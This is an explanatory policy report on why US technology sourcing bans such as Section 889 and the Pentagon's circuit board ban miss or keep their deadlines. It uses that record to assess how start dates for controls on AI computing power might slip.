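# Why deadlines for technology sourcing bans slip, and what that predicts for controls on AI computing power

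## What a sourcing ban is, and the six ways its deadline can slip

A sourcing ban is a rule against buying hardware from named firms or countries, or against contracting with people who use it. Governments pass such bans when they suspect that a foreign supplier could spy through its equipment, switch it off, or withhold spare parts in a dispute. In the United States, Congress has put most of them into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence law. The best known, Section 889 of the act for 2019, covers telecom and video surveillance equipment from Huawei, ZTE and other Chinese firms. Each ban sets at least one deadline, and many of these deadlines have slipped because officials postponed them, granted exceptions, or never wrote the regulation needed to put them into effect.

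This history now matters outside procurement. Several proposals to slow or steer artificial intelligence would work by controlling the chips developers use to train their models, and those controls would need start dates too. Past bans are the obvious basis for forecasting whether those dates would slip, but they include different kinds of rules, and a delay in one kind can be poor evidence about another.

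### Four instruments

A sourcing ban restricts the buyer's future purchases, so an agency that already owns the banned cameras can usually keep using them. The wider version bars contracts with users of the equipment, so a firm that sells office furniture to the government must find out who made its own phone system.

A removal mandate requires owners to take out equipment they have already installed. Its difficulty depends on the installed base, meaning the restricted equipment in use when the restriction passes. Someone has to locate each unit, pay for a replacement, send a technician and keep the service running in the meantime. A buyer can stop new purchases overnight if a substitute exists, but a telecom operator can't replace thousands of radios that quickly, however much it spends.

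An export control requires the seller to get a licence before sending listed goods or technology to certain countries or users. It doesn't require anyone in the seller's own country to remove or replace anything. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the American controls, including those on AI chips that began in 2022. Agencies write these controls as thresholds and enforce them by licensing shipments, according to *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a critical account of how officials came to see computing hardware as the way to control AI. A chip needs a licence only if it exceeds the listed performance.

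The fourth instrument, a limit on large training runs, binds the AI developer. It rests on a compute threshold, a number of training operations above which a legal duty applies ("compute" is the computing power used to train and run AI models). The strictest versions are drafts. One of them, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, would have inspectors monitor training runs of 10^22 operations or more. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about a week to do that much, since each performs roughly 10^15 operations a second and a week has about 600,000 seconds. The drafters would have preferred to limit what the finished system can do. The number of operations is a stand-in that a developer can work out before training starts.

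### From a statute to a working prohibition

A statute alone is often not enough to put a ban into practice. Contracting officers need a clause to put into contracts, and sellers need to know whether a subsidiary counts as the named firm. Congress therefore gives agencies the power to write binding regulations. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* describes this practice and the procedures that constrain it. An implementing rule is the regulation an agency must write before anyone can apply a statute in practice.

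The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) sets out the stages of rulemaking, which are much the same across the government. An agency that is still gathering information may publish an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which invites suggestions before a draft exists. The agency then publishes the proposed rule, usually with its full text, in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The public usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and sometimes 180 or more if the rule is complicated. In the final rule, the agency must answer the major criticisms and explain why it rejected the alternatives. OIRA, the White House's regulatory review office, examines significant rules before the agency publishes the proposal and again before it publishes the final rule.

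A final rule has an effective date, when it gains legal force, generally at least 30 days after publication, or 60 days for the rules with the largest economic effects. It may also have a compliance date, when those it covers must start to obey it, and this can be much later. If an agency publishes a ban in March, makes it effective in May and sets compliance for the following January, a newspaper can correctly report in May that the ban has taken effect, even though buyers can keep buying the banned technology until January. Enforcement follows the compliance date and consists of guidance, inspections and penalties. The Office of the Federal Register notes in its training material that, under the Administrative Procedure Act, agencies cannot enforce an unpublished rule.

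These steps quickly use up the time before a deadline. OIRA generally finishes a review within 90 days and may take 45 for a rule it has already seen, according to the *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme. The governing executive order recommends at least 60 days for comments. If every step takes its usual time, the total is 90 + 60 + 45 + 60 = 255 days, or 300 if the second review also takes 90. A statute that requires a rule to bind within a year of enactment then leaves the agency between 65 and 110 days to write the text, read the comments and answer them. OIRA can finish sooner, but a one-year deadline for a contested rule is tight even when nobody is obstructing it.

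An agency with "good cause" can use a shortcut and publish an interim final rule, which skips the proposal, can bind immediately and takes comments afterwards. *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that agencies issued 128 of the 1,177 major rules they published between January 2013 and January 2025 without a prior proposal. Of those 128, 116 were interim final rules, and agencies cited good cause for 82 of the 116. Outside the pandemic years, agencies used the shortcut for only two to ten major rules a year, so a forecaster should not assume it for an ordinary ban. The text of an interim rule may also still change after it takes effect, since agencies asked for comments on 99 percent of these rules and received them on 94 percent.

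The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to propose a rule and take comments, but it exempts military and foreign affairs functions, which naturally include export controls, and public contracts, which include sourcing bans. The contracts exemption has limited effect because a separate procurement statute requires public comment on most significant buying rules. BIS can therefore often put a control into force on the day it publishes the text, while the agencies that write purchasing rules usually need months. This gap alone is reason to expect the two instruments to differ in how often they meet their deadlines.

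### Six forms of slip

A slip is any gap between what a restriction was supposed to do on its date and what it did. For example, a hypothetical law might forbid government agencies to buy drones from a list of foreign firms, starting on 1 January 2030. It could slip in any of these ways.

| Form | What happens | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Postponement | The government moves the date before it arrives | In November 2029 Congress moves the start to January 2031 |
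| Waiver | An official permits a named agency, firm or class of goods not to comply for a time | The forest service may go on buying until mid-2031, because no other drone carries its sensors |
| Carve-out | The text of the law or rule removes some goods, buyers or uses | The law does not apply to drones for search and rescue |
| Missing rule | The date passes before the agency has written the implementing rule | In January 2030 contracting officers have no clause to insert, and they keep buying |
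| Suspension | The restriction starts, and then an agency or a court halts it for a time | In June 2030 the government halts the ban for a year as part of a trade deal |
| Withdrawal | The government gives the restriction up, before or after its date | A new administration has the ban repealed in 2031 |

Waivers and carve-outs can allow the same purchase, but a waiver expires unless an official renews it, while a carve-out lasts until someone amends the text. An agency that wants to withdraw a published rule must generally repeat the steps it took to issue it. Congress can act faster by passing a joint resolution of disapproval that the president signs. The rule is then void, and the agency cannot reissue it in the same form without new permission.

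The better baseline for measuring slips is the general prohibition, read without its exceptions, so a carve-out counts as a slip even if it was in the original law. One could object that legislators presumably intended any exception they wrote in on the first day, so nothing slipped. But if those didn't count, a ban with enormous exceptions would score as a complete success as long as Congress included them early. Calling a carve-out a slip doesn't imply that it was unwise, and the search-and-rescue exception above may well be good policy.

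Evasion is a separate matter. A smuggler who breaks a rule in force has not moved its date, and the remedy is enforcement.

### Measuring a slip with two numbers

A slip can be measured by the number of months between the promised date and the day the late part of the restriction starts to bind, and by the share of the intended scope that started on time.

Suppose that agencies spend $400 million a year on drones from the listed firms. The carve-out for search and rescue exempts $60 million of that, or 15 percent, and waivers exempt another $100 million, or 25 percent, for 18 months. The remaining $240 million of purchases stops on 1 January 2030, so the share that started on the date is 60 percent. The time lost is 18 months for the purchases under waivers. For those under the carve-out, it is recorded as "permanent" rather than as a large number.

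Now suppose that Congress had instead postponed the whole ban by 12 months, with no exceptions. The share on the date is zero and the time lost is 12 months. After three years, the ban with exceptions has stopped $870 million of purchases and the postponed ban $800 million. The two are level at 50 months, and after five years the postponed ban is ahead, at $1.6 billion against $1.55 billion. A single score can therefore rank them only for a chosen time horizon, which should be short for a restriction whose value fades quickly.

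The other forms fit the same two columns. For a missing rule, the share is zero and the time lost is still growing. A suspended ban can have met its deadline in full, and the months of suspension then count as time lost. Each entry needs to state its unit of scope, because the 15 percent of purchases in a carve-out may include most of the equipment that worried the legislators.

### Why compute, and why a late control is worth less

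Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling, tracking or limiting access to compute. In 2026 it was part of a public argument about slowing AI down. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for legislation to pace development, though he considers an outright pause infeasible and undesirable. Some proposals would base limits on other measures, such as how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, which Kaplan (2026) considers in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. But Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, argue that any plan that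 works must either cut an input to AI development or make developers use their inputs less efficiently, and compute is the input that outsiders can most easily count.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for controlling AI computing power. Large clusters are hard to hide because 20,000 H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two users cannot have the same computing power at the same moment. A published algorithm or dataset, however, can be copied endlessly at almost no cost. The US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Chips also have measurable specifications, and few firms can make the best ones. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for advanced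 chips in 2020, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

Critics doubt that compute matters as much as its convenience for regulators suggests. *The LLM Mirage* argues that the idea of governing compute has succeeded partly because it fits how agencies already work, since officials can inspect and license chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists ways developers can gain capability without a large training run. They can let a finished model work longer on each answer, train a small model on a larger one's output, or fine-tune an existing model, typically using under 1 percent of the original compute. Even Sastry and colleagues concede that AI becomes "somewhat less governable" each year as training gets cheaper.

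That last concession matters for deadlines because the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that a developer needs about a sixth as much each year. Suppose a legislature sets a limit of 10^26 operations because it fears what a model trained with that much compute could do today. If the limit starts one year late, developers can reach the same capability with about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, and after two years with about 2.8 × 10^24. A limit still set at 10^26 would no longer catch the models it was meant to control. Published estimates of the decline range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, according to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*, so a one-year slip could matter less than in this example or much more.

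Barnett adds two losses from delay. Chips keep spreading to more owners in more countries, and inspectors would have to find them all later. Developers also keep training models. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards, and no government can verify that a developer has deleted every copy. The comparison with older bans is weakest here. When a ban on foreign routers slips, more routers are installed, but operators can still spend the money and labour to remove them, whereas no removal mandate can recall a model trained because a limit on training slipped.

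How much this should worry legislators depends on whether the models trained in the meantime are dangerous. Barnett acknowledges that nobody can currently measure where the point of no return lies, and he concludes that governments should act early. Someone who thinks dangerous models are years away could accept every step of the argument about chips and algorithms and still prefer to take the extra year to write a better rule.

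## Section 889: a ban that started on time with exceptions

In June 2020 the Pentagon asked Congress to delay the second half of Section 889 by a year. That half forbids agencies to do business with companies that use equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese firms. Congress did not change the date, and the ban started as planned on 13 August 2020. Officials had published the rule implementing it only a month before, and they still had not made that rule final in autumn 2026. The Pentagon did get an exemption for low-risk goods, which lasted two years.

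### What the two parts forbid

Section 889 became law on 13 August 2018. Wifcon, a website about federal contracting, gives the full text in *Sec. 889. Prohibition on Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services or Equipment*. Part A barred agencies from obtaining equipment, systems or services that depend on the listed technology from 13 August 2019. Congress set the deadline for Part B, which covers what the government's suppliers use, a year later. Another clause keeps grant and loan money from paying for the same equipment. The House of Representatives had proposed a single deadline of 1 January 2021 for both parts, nearly 17 months later than the final deadline for purchases and nearly five months later than the one for contractors.

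The law covers all telecom equipment made by Huawei and ZTE. It covers equipment from the radio maker Hytera and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua only when it is used for public safety, guarding government buildings, watching critical infrastructure or other national security purposes. The same rules apply to subsidiaries and affiliates of all five companies. The Secretary of Defense can add any company that he reasonably believes the Chinese government owns, controls or is otherwise connected to.

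Part B, the unusual half, bars contracts with "an entity that uses any equipment, system, or service that uses" the listed technology. Because of the second "uses", a company that has never bought anything from Huawei can still fall under the ban if the phone service it rents runs on Huawei switches. The ban also covers a company's use of the technology outside its government work. *Expired* (Mayer Brown, 2022) gives the example of a contractor whose office in Thailand uses Huawei equipment. Agencies can't sign with that contractor, even if the Thai office has nothing to do with any American contract. The reasoning is that a spy who gets into a contractor's systems anywhere may reach sensitive data.

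The ban applies only if the technology is a "substantial or essential component of any system" or "critical technology as part of any system". The purchasing rules define the first as a part the system needs to work properly. The second phrase comes from a 2018 law on foreign investment and refers mostly to technologies on export control lists.

Congress also wrote two exceptions. Agencies may still buy a service that connects to someone else's facilities, such as roaming, interconnection or backhaul (the links between a network's core and its outlying branches). The ban also leaves out equipment that can neither route user data nor make it visible. The FAR Council, which writes the government's common purchasing rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation, decided that the first exception applies only to services an agency buys. A contractor that relies on the listed equipment for its own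 backhaul therefore needs a waiver.

### Two ways to get a waiver

An agency head could waive the ban once for a company that asked. The company had to give a compelling reason for needing more time, list all the banned equipment in its supply chain, and submit a plan for removing it. The agency sent the list and the plan to Congress. Waivers could last no more than two years after each part took effect, so they ended by 13 August 2021 for Part A and 13 August 2022 for Part B.

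The FAR Council also required agencies to consult the intelligence director's office on whether a waiver would materially increase the risk to national security, and to give 15 days' notice before granting it, except in an emergency. The Council expected each waiver to take at least a few weeks, and noted that an agency in a hurry could instead give the contract to a company that didn't need a waiver.

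The second power belongs to the Director of National Intelligence, who only has to find that a waiver is in the national security interest. The law sets no end date for these waivers and requires no phase-out plan. The director can also waive the ban for a whole category of purchases, which the Pentagon later asked for.

### The argument over the date

The FAR Council published the rule for Part A as an interim rule on 13 August 2019, the day the ban began. LexBlog's *Section 889 Update* (2019), a legal briefing, noted definitions that the rule left unresolved. The Council had to issue a second interim rule in December 2019 because the government's contractor database had not been ready to accept one annual declaration in place of a new one with every offer. It sped up its work on Part B only after that. Officials held four public meetings between July 2019 and March 2020, and then the pandemic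 pulled staff away. The interim rule for Part B came out on 14 July 2020, 701 days into a 731-day period.

On 10 June, Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, had already asked the House Armed Services Committee for a delay. According to Crowell & Moring's *Industry & DoD Push for Delay in Implementing the Section 889(a)(1)(B) Prohibition* (2020), she doubted that the Pentagon could be ready by August, or sure of full compliance within two years, and suggested one more year. As an example, she said a major contractor could lose its business with the Pentagon because a supplier six or seven levels down had "one camera in a parking lot".

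Trade associations made a similar case. Defense News' *Pentagon wins brief waiver from government's Huawei ban* (2020) reported that the National Defense Industrial Association wanted a yearlong extension, and that it and the Professional Services Council argued that companies should focus on recovering from the pandemic. The industry hoped Congress would add a delay to a relief bill, but talks on the bill broke down. Kea Matory of the National Defense Industrial Association also told Defense One's *Pentagon Extends Deadline for Contractors' Ban on Chinese Equipment* (2020) that the equipment doesn't necessarily have "Huawei, ZTE stamped on the side". She said her members mostly agreed with the purpose of the ban, but small firms could not afford to lose contracts while they worked out how to comply.

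The Council replied in the interim rule, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Federal Acquisition Circular 2020–08; Introduction* (2020). The statute would take effect on 13 August whether or not a rule existed. Without one, each agency would have had to write its own version, and contractors might have refused to sign for fear of lawsuits over false declarations. The Council therefore took the shortcut of issuing an interim rule. It also kept very small purchases and ordinary commercial products within the ban, reasoning that a supplier's compromised network is no safer when the purchase is small or the product is ordinary.

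Two parts of the rule addressed some of the industry's complaints. First, a company only needs to make a "reasonable inquiry", not carry out an audit, before declaring that it doesn't use the equipment. The inquiry must be "designed to uncover any information in the entity's possession" about who made the equipment. Second, Part B applies only to the company that signs with the government, so a subcontractor's parking lot camera does not by itself disqualify the main contractor. Lord's example was a fair worry in June but mostly out of date by mid-July, though it could still come true if the main contractor itself used the subcontractor's system.

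The complaint about timing is better supported. Contractors had known the date for two years, but they learned what counted as an adequate search only 30 days before they had to declare the result. This happened because the Council had spent most of the first 16 months on Part A, not because the statutory period was too short. Based on the length of each rulemaking stage, 300 days would have covered the formal steps.

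### The $12 billion estimate

The Council estimated that the interim rule would cost contractors at least $12 billion in the first year and $2.4 billion in each later year. It estimated that agencies would spend another $11 billion in the first year, mostly on reading what contractors sent them. It also warned that some firms would leave the federal market and that prices would rise.

Nearly all of the $12 billion came from one form. The Council assumed that 102,792 contractors would each make 378 declarations a year, at three hours apiece and $94.76 an hour, which comes to about $11 billion. But it was already planning to let companies declare once a year. SBA Office of Advocacy's *FAR Council Publishes Interim Rule Prohibiting Contracts with Entities Using Certain Telecommunications* (2020) describes the second interim rule for Part B, which made this change. The rule was issued on 27 August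 2020, two weeks after the ban began, and took effect on 26 October. With one declaration a year per contractor, the same calculation gives about $29 million. The true figure is somewhat higher because companies that report using the equipment still have to declare with every offer.

The Council couldn't estimate the cost that worried industry most, because it had no reliable data on how much of the equipment contractors owned or what replacing it would cost. One of the few figures it cited was the Rural Wireless Association's estimate that the ban would affect at least a quarter of its carriers. To estimate the paperwork, the Council assumed 20,000 waiver requests at 160 hours each, and admitted that it had no data to support that number. The $12 billion is therefore a poor guide to the burden of the ban. It may be too high because it counts a form that the government soon simplified, and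 too low because it leaves out finding and replacing the equipment.

### The Pentagon's 25 months

A day after Part B took effect, Defense News reported that John Ratcliffe, the Director of National Intelligence, had given the Pentagon a waiver until 30 September 2020 while he considered a broader one. Lord had argued that the military needed to keep equipping and feeding its troops. Ratcliffe asked her for more information on the added risks, how to reduce them and plans to buy from other sources.

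Lord told reporters that the waiver covered food, clothing, maintenance services, non-electronic construction materials and other low-risk items, but not major weapons systems or the work that supports them. The aim was to finish the year's buying before the money expired at the end of September. The waiver depended on what a company sold, regardless of the equipment it used. A caterer with Hikvision cameras at its warehouse could keep supplying meals, while a radar manufacturer with the same cameras could not sign a new contract. This makes some sense if a caterer's network holds less sensitive information.

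The ban's start confused contractors. Some had already received contract changes from their contracting officers when they read in the press that there might be a waiver. Days later, Matory still hadn't seen an official notice, and her members were sending her the news story and asking what it meant.

Lord also said that the Pentagon was not seeking any other extensions. On 29 September, the day before the waiver ran out, Ratcliffe extended it to 30 September 2022, as PilieroMazza's *DOD Extends Section 889 Waiver to September 30, 2022* (2020) reported. A month later, the Associated General Contractors of America complained in *Impact on Construction Unclear* (2020) that there was still no public guidance explaining what "low risk" meant. Mayer Brown later wrote that the waiver used a list of product and service codes.

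The Pentagon's waiver ended on schedule. Agency heads had lost the power to grant waivers in August 2022, so only the Director of National Intelligence could have given the Pentagon more time. Blank Rome's *DoD Section 889 Telecommunications Prohibition Waiver Expires* (2022) told defence contractors that they had to comply with Part B from 1 October 2022.

### Still an interim rule in 2026

The ban operated without a final rule because the interim rules were already binding. *Section 889 Policies*, the government's list, shows four interim rules, two for each part, the last from August 2020. As of October 2022, the final rule for Part B was due the following month, according to Mayer Brown. Almost three years later, the Federal Register's *Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (2025) still listed both parts as awaiting final rules, now forecast for May 2026.

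What arrived instead, on 23 June 2026, was a new proposal. The FAR Council folded Section 889 into a rewrite of the whole purchasing rulebook, which puts it in one place with the bans on Kaspersky software, ByteDance apps and certain foreign drones. The law firm Wiley describes the changes in *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework* (2026). Some would narrow the ban or make it easier to follow:

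- An employee's use of a personal device would not count as the company's use, and neither would commercial sales, maintenance, testing or warranty work.
- A company would declare compliance simply by submitting an offer, unless it attached a disclosure.
- It would have 72 hours to report equipment it discovered later, where the 2020 rule allows one business day.

Other definitions could widen the ban. Equipment would count as "produced" by Huawei if Huawei had designed it or licensed the intellectual property, and "critical technology" would mean any technology that a system needs to function adequately. So in 2026, the meaning of a test that contractors have had to apply since 2019 was still unsettled.

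The FAR rewrite was still unfinished in the autumn. Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* covers a further batch of proposals. According to Federal News Network's *In 'unusual arrangement,' Rhodes continues to drive FAR overhaul* (1 October 2026), officials had asked Kevin Rhodes, the overhaul's leader, to stay on in a limited role to help finish it. Congress has already modeled a ban on certain semiconductors on Section 889, and that ban starts on 23 December 2027, according to a Federal Register notice.

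The interim rule for Part B applies only to the legal entity that signs the contract. In July 2020 the Council said it was considering whether to include that entity's American parents, subsidiaries and affiliates in a final rule that would take effect by 13 August 2021. The Council never issued a final rule, so the ban was not extended to them. A corporate group can in principle keep its Hikvision cameras in one company and sign government contracts through another, provided the second doesn't use the first one's systems.

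The delay also weakens the case for the extra year that Lord wanted. She assumed that more time would produce a clearer rule and better-prepared companies. It might well have helped the companies, but the Council had more than five extra years and did not finish the rule. The first year of Section 889 is evidence against the reply that officials lost their urgency because an interim rule was already in force, and that postponing the ban would have kept them working. The Council had a firm deadline for Part A that year and published on the last possible day.

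### What is known about compliance

Compliance depends on the companies' own declarations. A false declaration is a breach of contract, and the agency can cancel the work over it. Mayer Brown warned that it could also lead to lawsuits for false claims. In November 2020 the Pentagon gave its contracting officers an automated tool that looks up each company's declaration in the contractor database. The tool does not check whether the declaration is true.

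An honest declaration can also be wrong, because the search covers only information the company already has. If a camera carries another brand's name, Dahua may never appear in the purchase records. The share of "does not use" answers would therefore overstate how much equipment is gone.

There is little evidence of enforcement. *Cyber*, the Pentagon's index of its Section 889 documents, lists memos on waivers, purchase cards and prototype contracts, but no audits. Inspectors would normally publish their findings elsewhere, though, so this is weak evidence that nobody has checked compliance.

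The estimated paperwork burden is now far lower than in 2020, when the Council expected the declarations to take 116.6 million hours a year. The Federal Register's *Information Collection; Paperwork Reduction Act Changes in FAR Case 2026-001* (2026) puts the annual burden at 213,987 hours, even though that figure also covers several other supply chain and information security requirements. The newer estimate assumes the simpler procedure in the 2026 proposal.

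### Scoring the ban

The law's dates and the dates on which each piece began to bind give the following record.

| Piece of the ban | Date in the law | Date it bound | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part A, government purchases | 13 August 2019 | 13 August 2019 | None |
| Part B, contractors' use, in general | 13 August 2020 | 13 August 2020 | None |
| Part B, the Pentagon's low-risk goods | 13 August 2020 | 1 October 2022 | About 25 months |
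| Part B, companies with an agency head's waiver | 13 August 2020 | By 13 August 2022 | Up to 24 months |
| Connecting services, and equipment that cannot route or read data | Same dates | Never | Permanent |

The share of the ban that started on time is harder to estimate. Someone with the Pentagon's list of codes could add up its spending under those codes in the federal procurement database, but the total would be too high, because most of that money presumably went to companies that didn't use the equipment. The ban would not have stopped those purchases.

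The waiver weakened the ban less than the year's delay that Lord requested would have if the waived goods made up less than about 47 percent of the purchases that Part B would otherwise have blocked. If that share is *x*, the waiver lost about 25.5 × *x* months of the ban, while a general delay would have lost 12. The two losses are equal when *x* is 12 / 25.5, or about 47 percent.

The real share was probably well under 47 percent, because the waiver applied to a single department and excluded its weapons and everything that supports them. But it may have been larger than the Pentagon's spending on food and clothing suggests. Caterers and building firms tend to buy cheap cameras without asking who made them, so they may have been overrepresented among the companies that Part B affected. The contractor database would help to settle the question, since it records which companies declared that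 they used the equipment.

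## Defence sourcing bans that wait for a rule

Contracting officers had an interim rule to apply when each half of Section 889 took effect. The Pentagon's ban on Chinese circuit boards starts on 1 January 2027, but in early December 2026 they still appeared to have no rule for it. The Pentagon had taken one public step, a request for comments that closed on 31 August. Congress had already delayed the ban once, by four years.

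A printed circuit board is the flat panel that carries a device's chips and the copper tracks between them. A hostile manufacturer could add hidden logic to a board or substitute counterfeit parts, and the buyer might never open the device to check. American factories cannot easily replace Chinese ones. The US share of world supply fell from about 30 percent to 4 percent over 30 years, and fewer than 145 American manufacturers remain, down from more than 2,000 in 2000. These figures come from the Printed Circuit Board Association of America (PCBAA), a manufacturers' group, as cited in *美国国防采购要排除中国PCB，本土企业先吵起来了* (2026), an article about the dispute over the ban on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

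### A later date and a wider ban

Congress passed the ban as Section 841 of the NDAA for fiscal 2021, which became law on 1 January 2021. In December 2021 Congress amended it in Section 851 of the act for fiscal 2022, moving the start date from 1 January 2023 to 1 January 2027, according to the text in Wifcon's *Modifications to Printed Circuit Board Acquisition Restrictions*. The ban is now codified at 10 U.S.C. 4873.

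Congress also changed which goods the ban covers. Section 841 left out commercial products, according to Crowell & Moring's *At Long Last, DoW Signals Rule Implementing PCB Prohibition and Commercial Exemptions* (2026). Since the rewrite, the ban has also covered boards in commercial products that end up in sensitive systems, unless the Pentagon writes a rule to exempt them. The Pentagon can exempt a purchase only if the contractor can meet minimum security requirements. The contractor must also either agree to specific steps to protect the item or already have methods the Secretary of Defense accepts for tracing its components.

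Section 851 also requires the Pentagon to avoid, "to the maximum extent practicable", making sellers of commercial goods certify compliance in their contracts. The Pentagon can extend the ban to more kinds of goods only after issuing final regulations that were open to comment for at least 12 months. Exemptions have no minimum comment period, so the Pentagon can narrow the ban faster than it can widen it.

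In effect, Congress gave up four years of a narrow ban to get a wider one. Whether that was a good trade depends on how many boards in sensitive systems arrive inside commercial products. The Pentagon didn't know the number in July 2026, when it asked commercial technology vendors what share of their defence sales goes into such systems. The Senate had proposed in 2021 that certain suppliers disclose boards from certain countries, which would have helped the Pentagon find out, but the final act used the House's text.

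### Which boards the ban covers

The ban covers a board only if it is of a "specified type". The board has to be part of a device that helps to route, connect, transmit or secure data and that people commonly connect to a network. It must also meet one of these conditions:

- It performs a mission-critical function in a product that is not commercial.
- It is part of a "defense security system", an information system used to command forces, built into a weapon or critical to a military mission. Payroll, logistics and other routine office systems don't count.
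- It is part of some other system that the contract itself identifies as sensitive to national security.

*DoD Seeks Feedback on 9 Areas in the PCB Acquisition Restrictions ANPR* (2026), a guide for contractors by the consultancy Redstone GCI, gives the example of a computer monitor with a Chinese board. The ban probably wouldn't apply if the Pentagon bought the monitor for an ordinary office, but it would apply if the same monitor were built into a major weapon. The example isn't clear-cut, because a monitor displays data and may not help route or transmit it. Because coverage also depends on the contract, nobody can draw up a complete list of covered boards in advance.

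The covered countries are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Pentagon plans to determine a board's origin by where the bare or partly made board is manufactured, according to the opening of the notice reprinted in Read's *U.S. Defense Acquisition Regulation Systems Seeks Public Comment on PCBs*. A board made in Shenzhen and fitted with chips in Mexico would presumably count as Chinese. A board from a Chinese-owned factory in Thailand is harder to classify, because the Pentagon describes the ban as covering companies that the four governments control as well as those on their territory.

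The U.S. Code's *Additional requirements pertaining to printed circuit boards* also exempts very small purchases (those below the micro-purchase threshold), whereas Section 889 covers them.

### The standards that the exemption needs

The exemption for commercial goods depends on security standards that the Pentagon has not finished. In Section 224 of the act for fiscal 2020, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set these standards for the microelectronics it buys and for the suppliers who make them. Under Section 851, a contractor must at a minimum comply with Section 224 before the Pentagon can exempt its commercial goods. In the summer of 2026, more than six years after the order, the Pentagon was still "in the process of establishing" the standards, according to I-Connect007's *American Made Advocacy* (2026), a column on behalf of PCBAA. Crowell & Moring expect the Pentagon to put them into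 effect together with the final rule on boards.

When a rule is missing, people usually keep buying what the ban was supposed to stop. Here, Congress put the ban in the statute but left the exemption to a rule. If there is no rule when the ban starts on 1 January 2027, no commercial board in a weapon or command system will qualify for the exemption, and the ban will legally be at its widest. Vendors who want more time therefore also need the rule.

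### A waiver that takes longer than the time left

The Pentagon opened the case in fiscal 2022 and described its plans on 2 July 2026 in an advance notice of proposed rulemaking. By then, 1,648 of the 1,831 days between the signing of Section 851 and the start of the ban had passed, or 90 percent. The FAR Council used an even larger share of its time on Part B of Section 889, but it ended with a rule that contracting officers could apply.

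Most of the notice concerns waivers, for cases where the market has no other board or the need is urgent. Section 889 relies on companies' own declarations, but for boards the Pentagon would not accept a supplier's word, because factories in the four countries "cannot legally or practically guarantee" the protection of sensitive design data. *DoD Considers Certification-Based Framework for Restricting Certain Printed Circuit Boards* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, lists four things a contractor would have to show:

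1. a current certificate under ISO/IEC 20243, a standard for trustworthy technology suppliers;
2. machine-level records under another standard, IPC-1782, showing where the base materials and the manufacturing machines came from;
3. independent testing of the board before anyone installs it, either by an assembler in the United States or an allied country with a certificate under the IPC-1791 standard or by a Pentagon laboratory;
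4. protection of the unclassified design files under the government's rules for sensitive information.

The contractor would add a justification based on what the market offers, an assessment of the system the board goes into, and a plan for finding a supplier elsewhere. If the contractor had a financial tie to the assembler that did the testing, a Pentagon laboratory would also have to check the result. The contractor would have to keep the test images for at least ten years and pass the requirements down to every subcontractor, including those selling commercial goods. Redstone GCI expects waivers to be rare.

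The Pentagon estimates that an IPC-1791 certificate takes 8 to 16 months, and certificates for the other two standards 3 to 11 months. An assembler that applied for IPC-1791 on the day of the notice would be certified between March and November 2027. On the first day, only contractors that could use an already certified assembler and had started on their own certificate by the autumn would have a chance of a waiver. The Pentagon seems to know this, because it also asked whether a phase-in of 12, 18 or 24 months would be reasonable.

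The Pentagon's own experience suggests that outside certification could cause more delay. On 13 July, eleven days after publishing the notice, it suspended the next phase of its cybersecurity certification programme, which was due in November 2026. *Class Deviation* (2026), issued by the Department of War, as the Pentagon is now also known, required buyers to remove certification requirements from contracts and allowed them to ask only for self-assessments. A week later, by contrast, President Trump signed an executive order that tightened the rules on waivers for Chinese materials. Contractors who want one must show that they looked for alternatives and have a plan to switch, according to Renshaw's *New executive order tightens defense supply chain waiver rules* (2026), published by Reuters. Christopher Tang of UCLA argued in an IndustryWeek opinion article, *Supply-Chain Restrictions for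 Defense Contractors Should Be Phased in, Not Rushed* (2026), that the order would hurt defence production in the coming years.

### Vendors want 36 months and board makers want none

In August the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents technology companies, asked the Pentagon to give commercial products 36 months after the final rule, according to Huxiu. It argued that manufacturers don't normally build a separate line for government customers, so they would have to either certify a whole commercial line and spread the cost over all their buyers, or pay for a second supply chain. It also objected that the Pentagon was turning an exemption for goods that meet a standard into a waiver that firms must request item by item. The statute's instruction to avoid certification for commercial goods gives ITI some support here, although Congress never promised those goods an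 unconditional exemption.

PCBAA wants the ban to start without further delay or loosening, because its members need orders to justify new factories and customers have little reason to switch suppliers if the date keeps moving. But the military market is small. Citi put global sales of aerospace and defence boards at about $1.4 billion, while the whole board market was worth about $85.8 billion in 2025. That 1.6 percent share is too small to make most commercial manufacturers change how they work, though it may be enough to support a few specialised American plants.

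TTM, the leading American board maker, announced a $130 million factory for military boards in 2023, with $30 million from the Pentagon, and opened it in June 2026. It expects full production in 2028, a year after the ban starts. This timeline supports ITI's view that capacity can't be added on demand. It also lends PCBAA some support, because TTM committed its money after Congress had fixed the 2027 date. But the Pentagon's $30 million may have mattered more than the date, and one factory isn't enough to tell.

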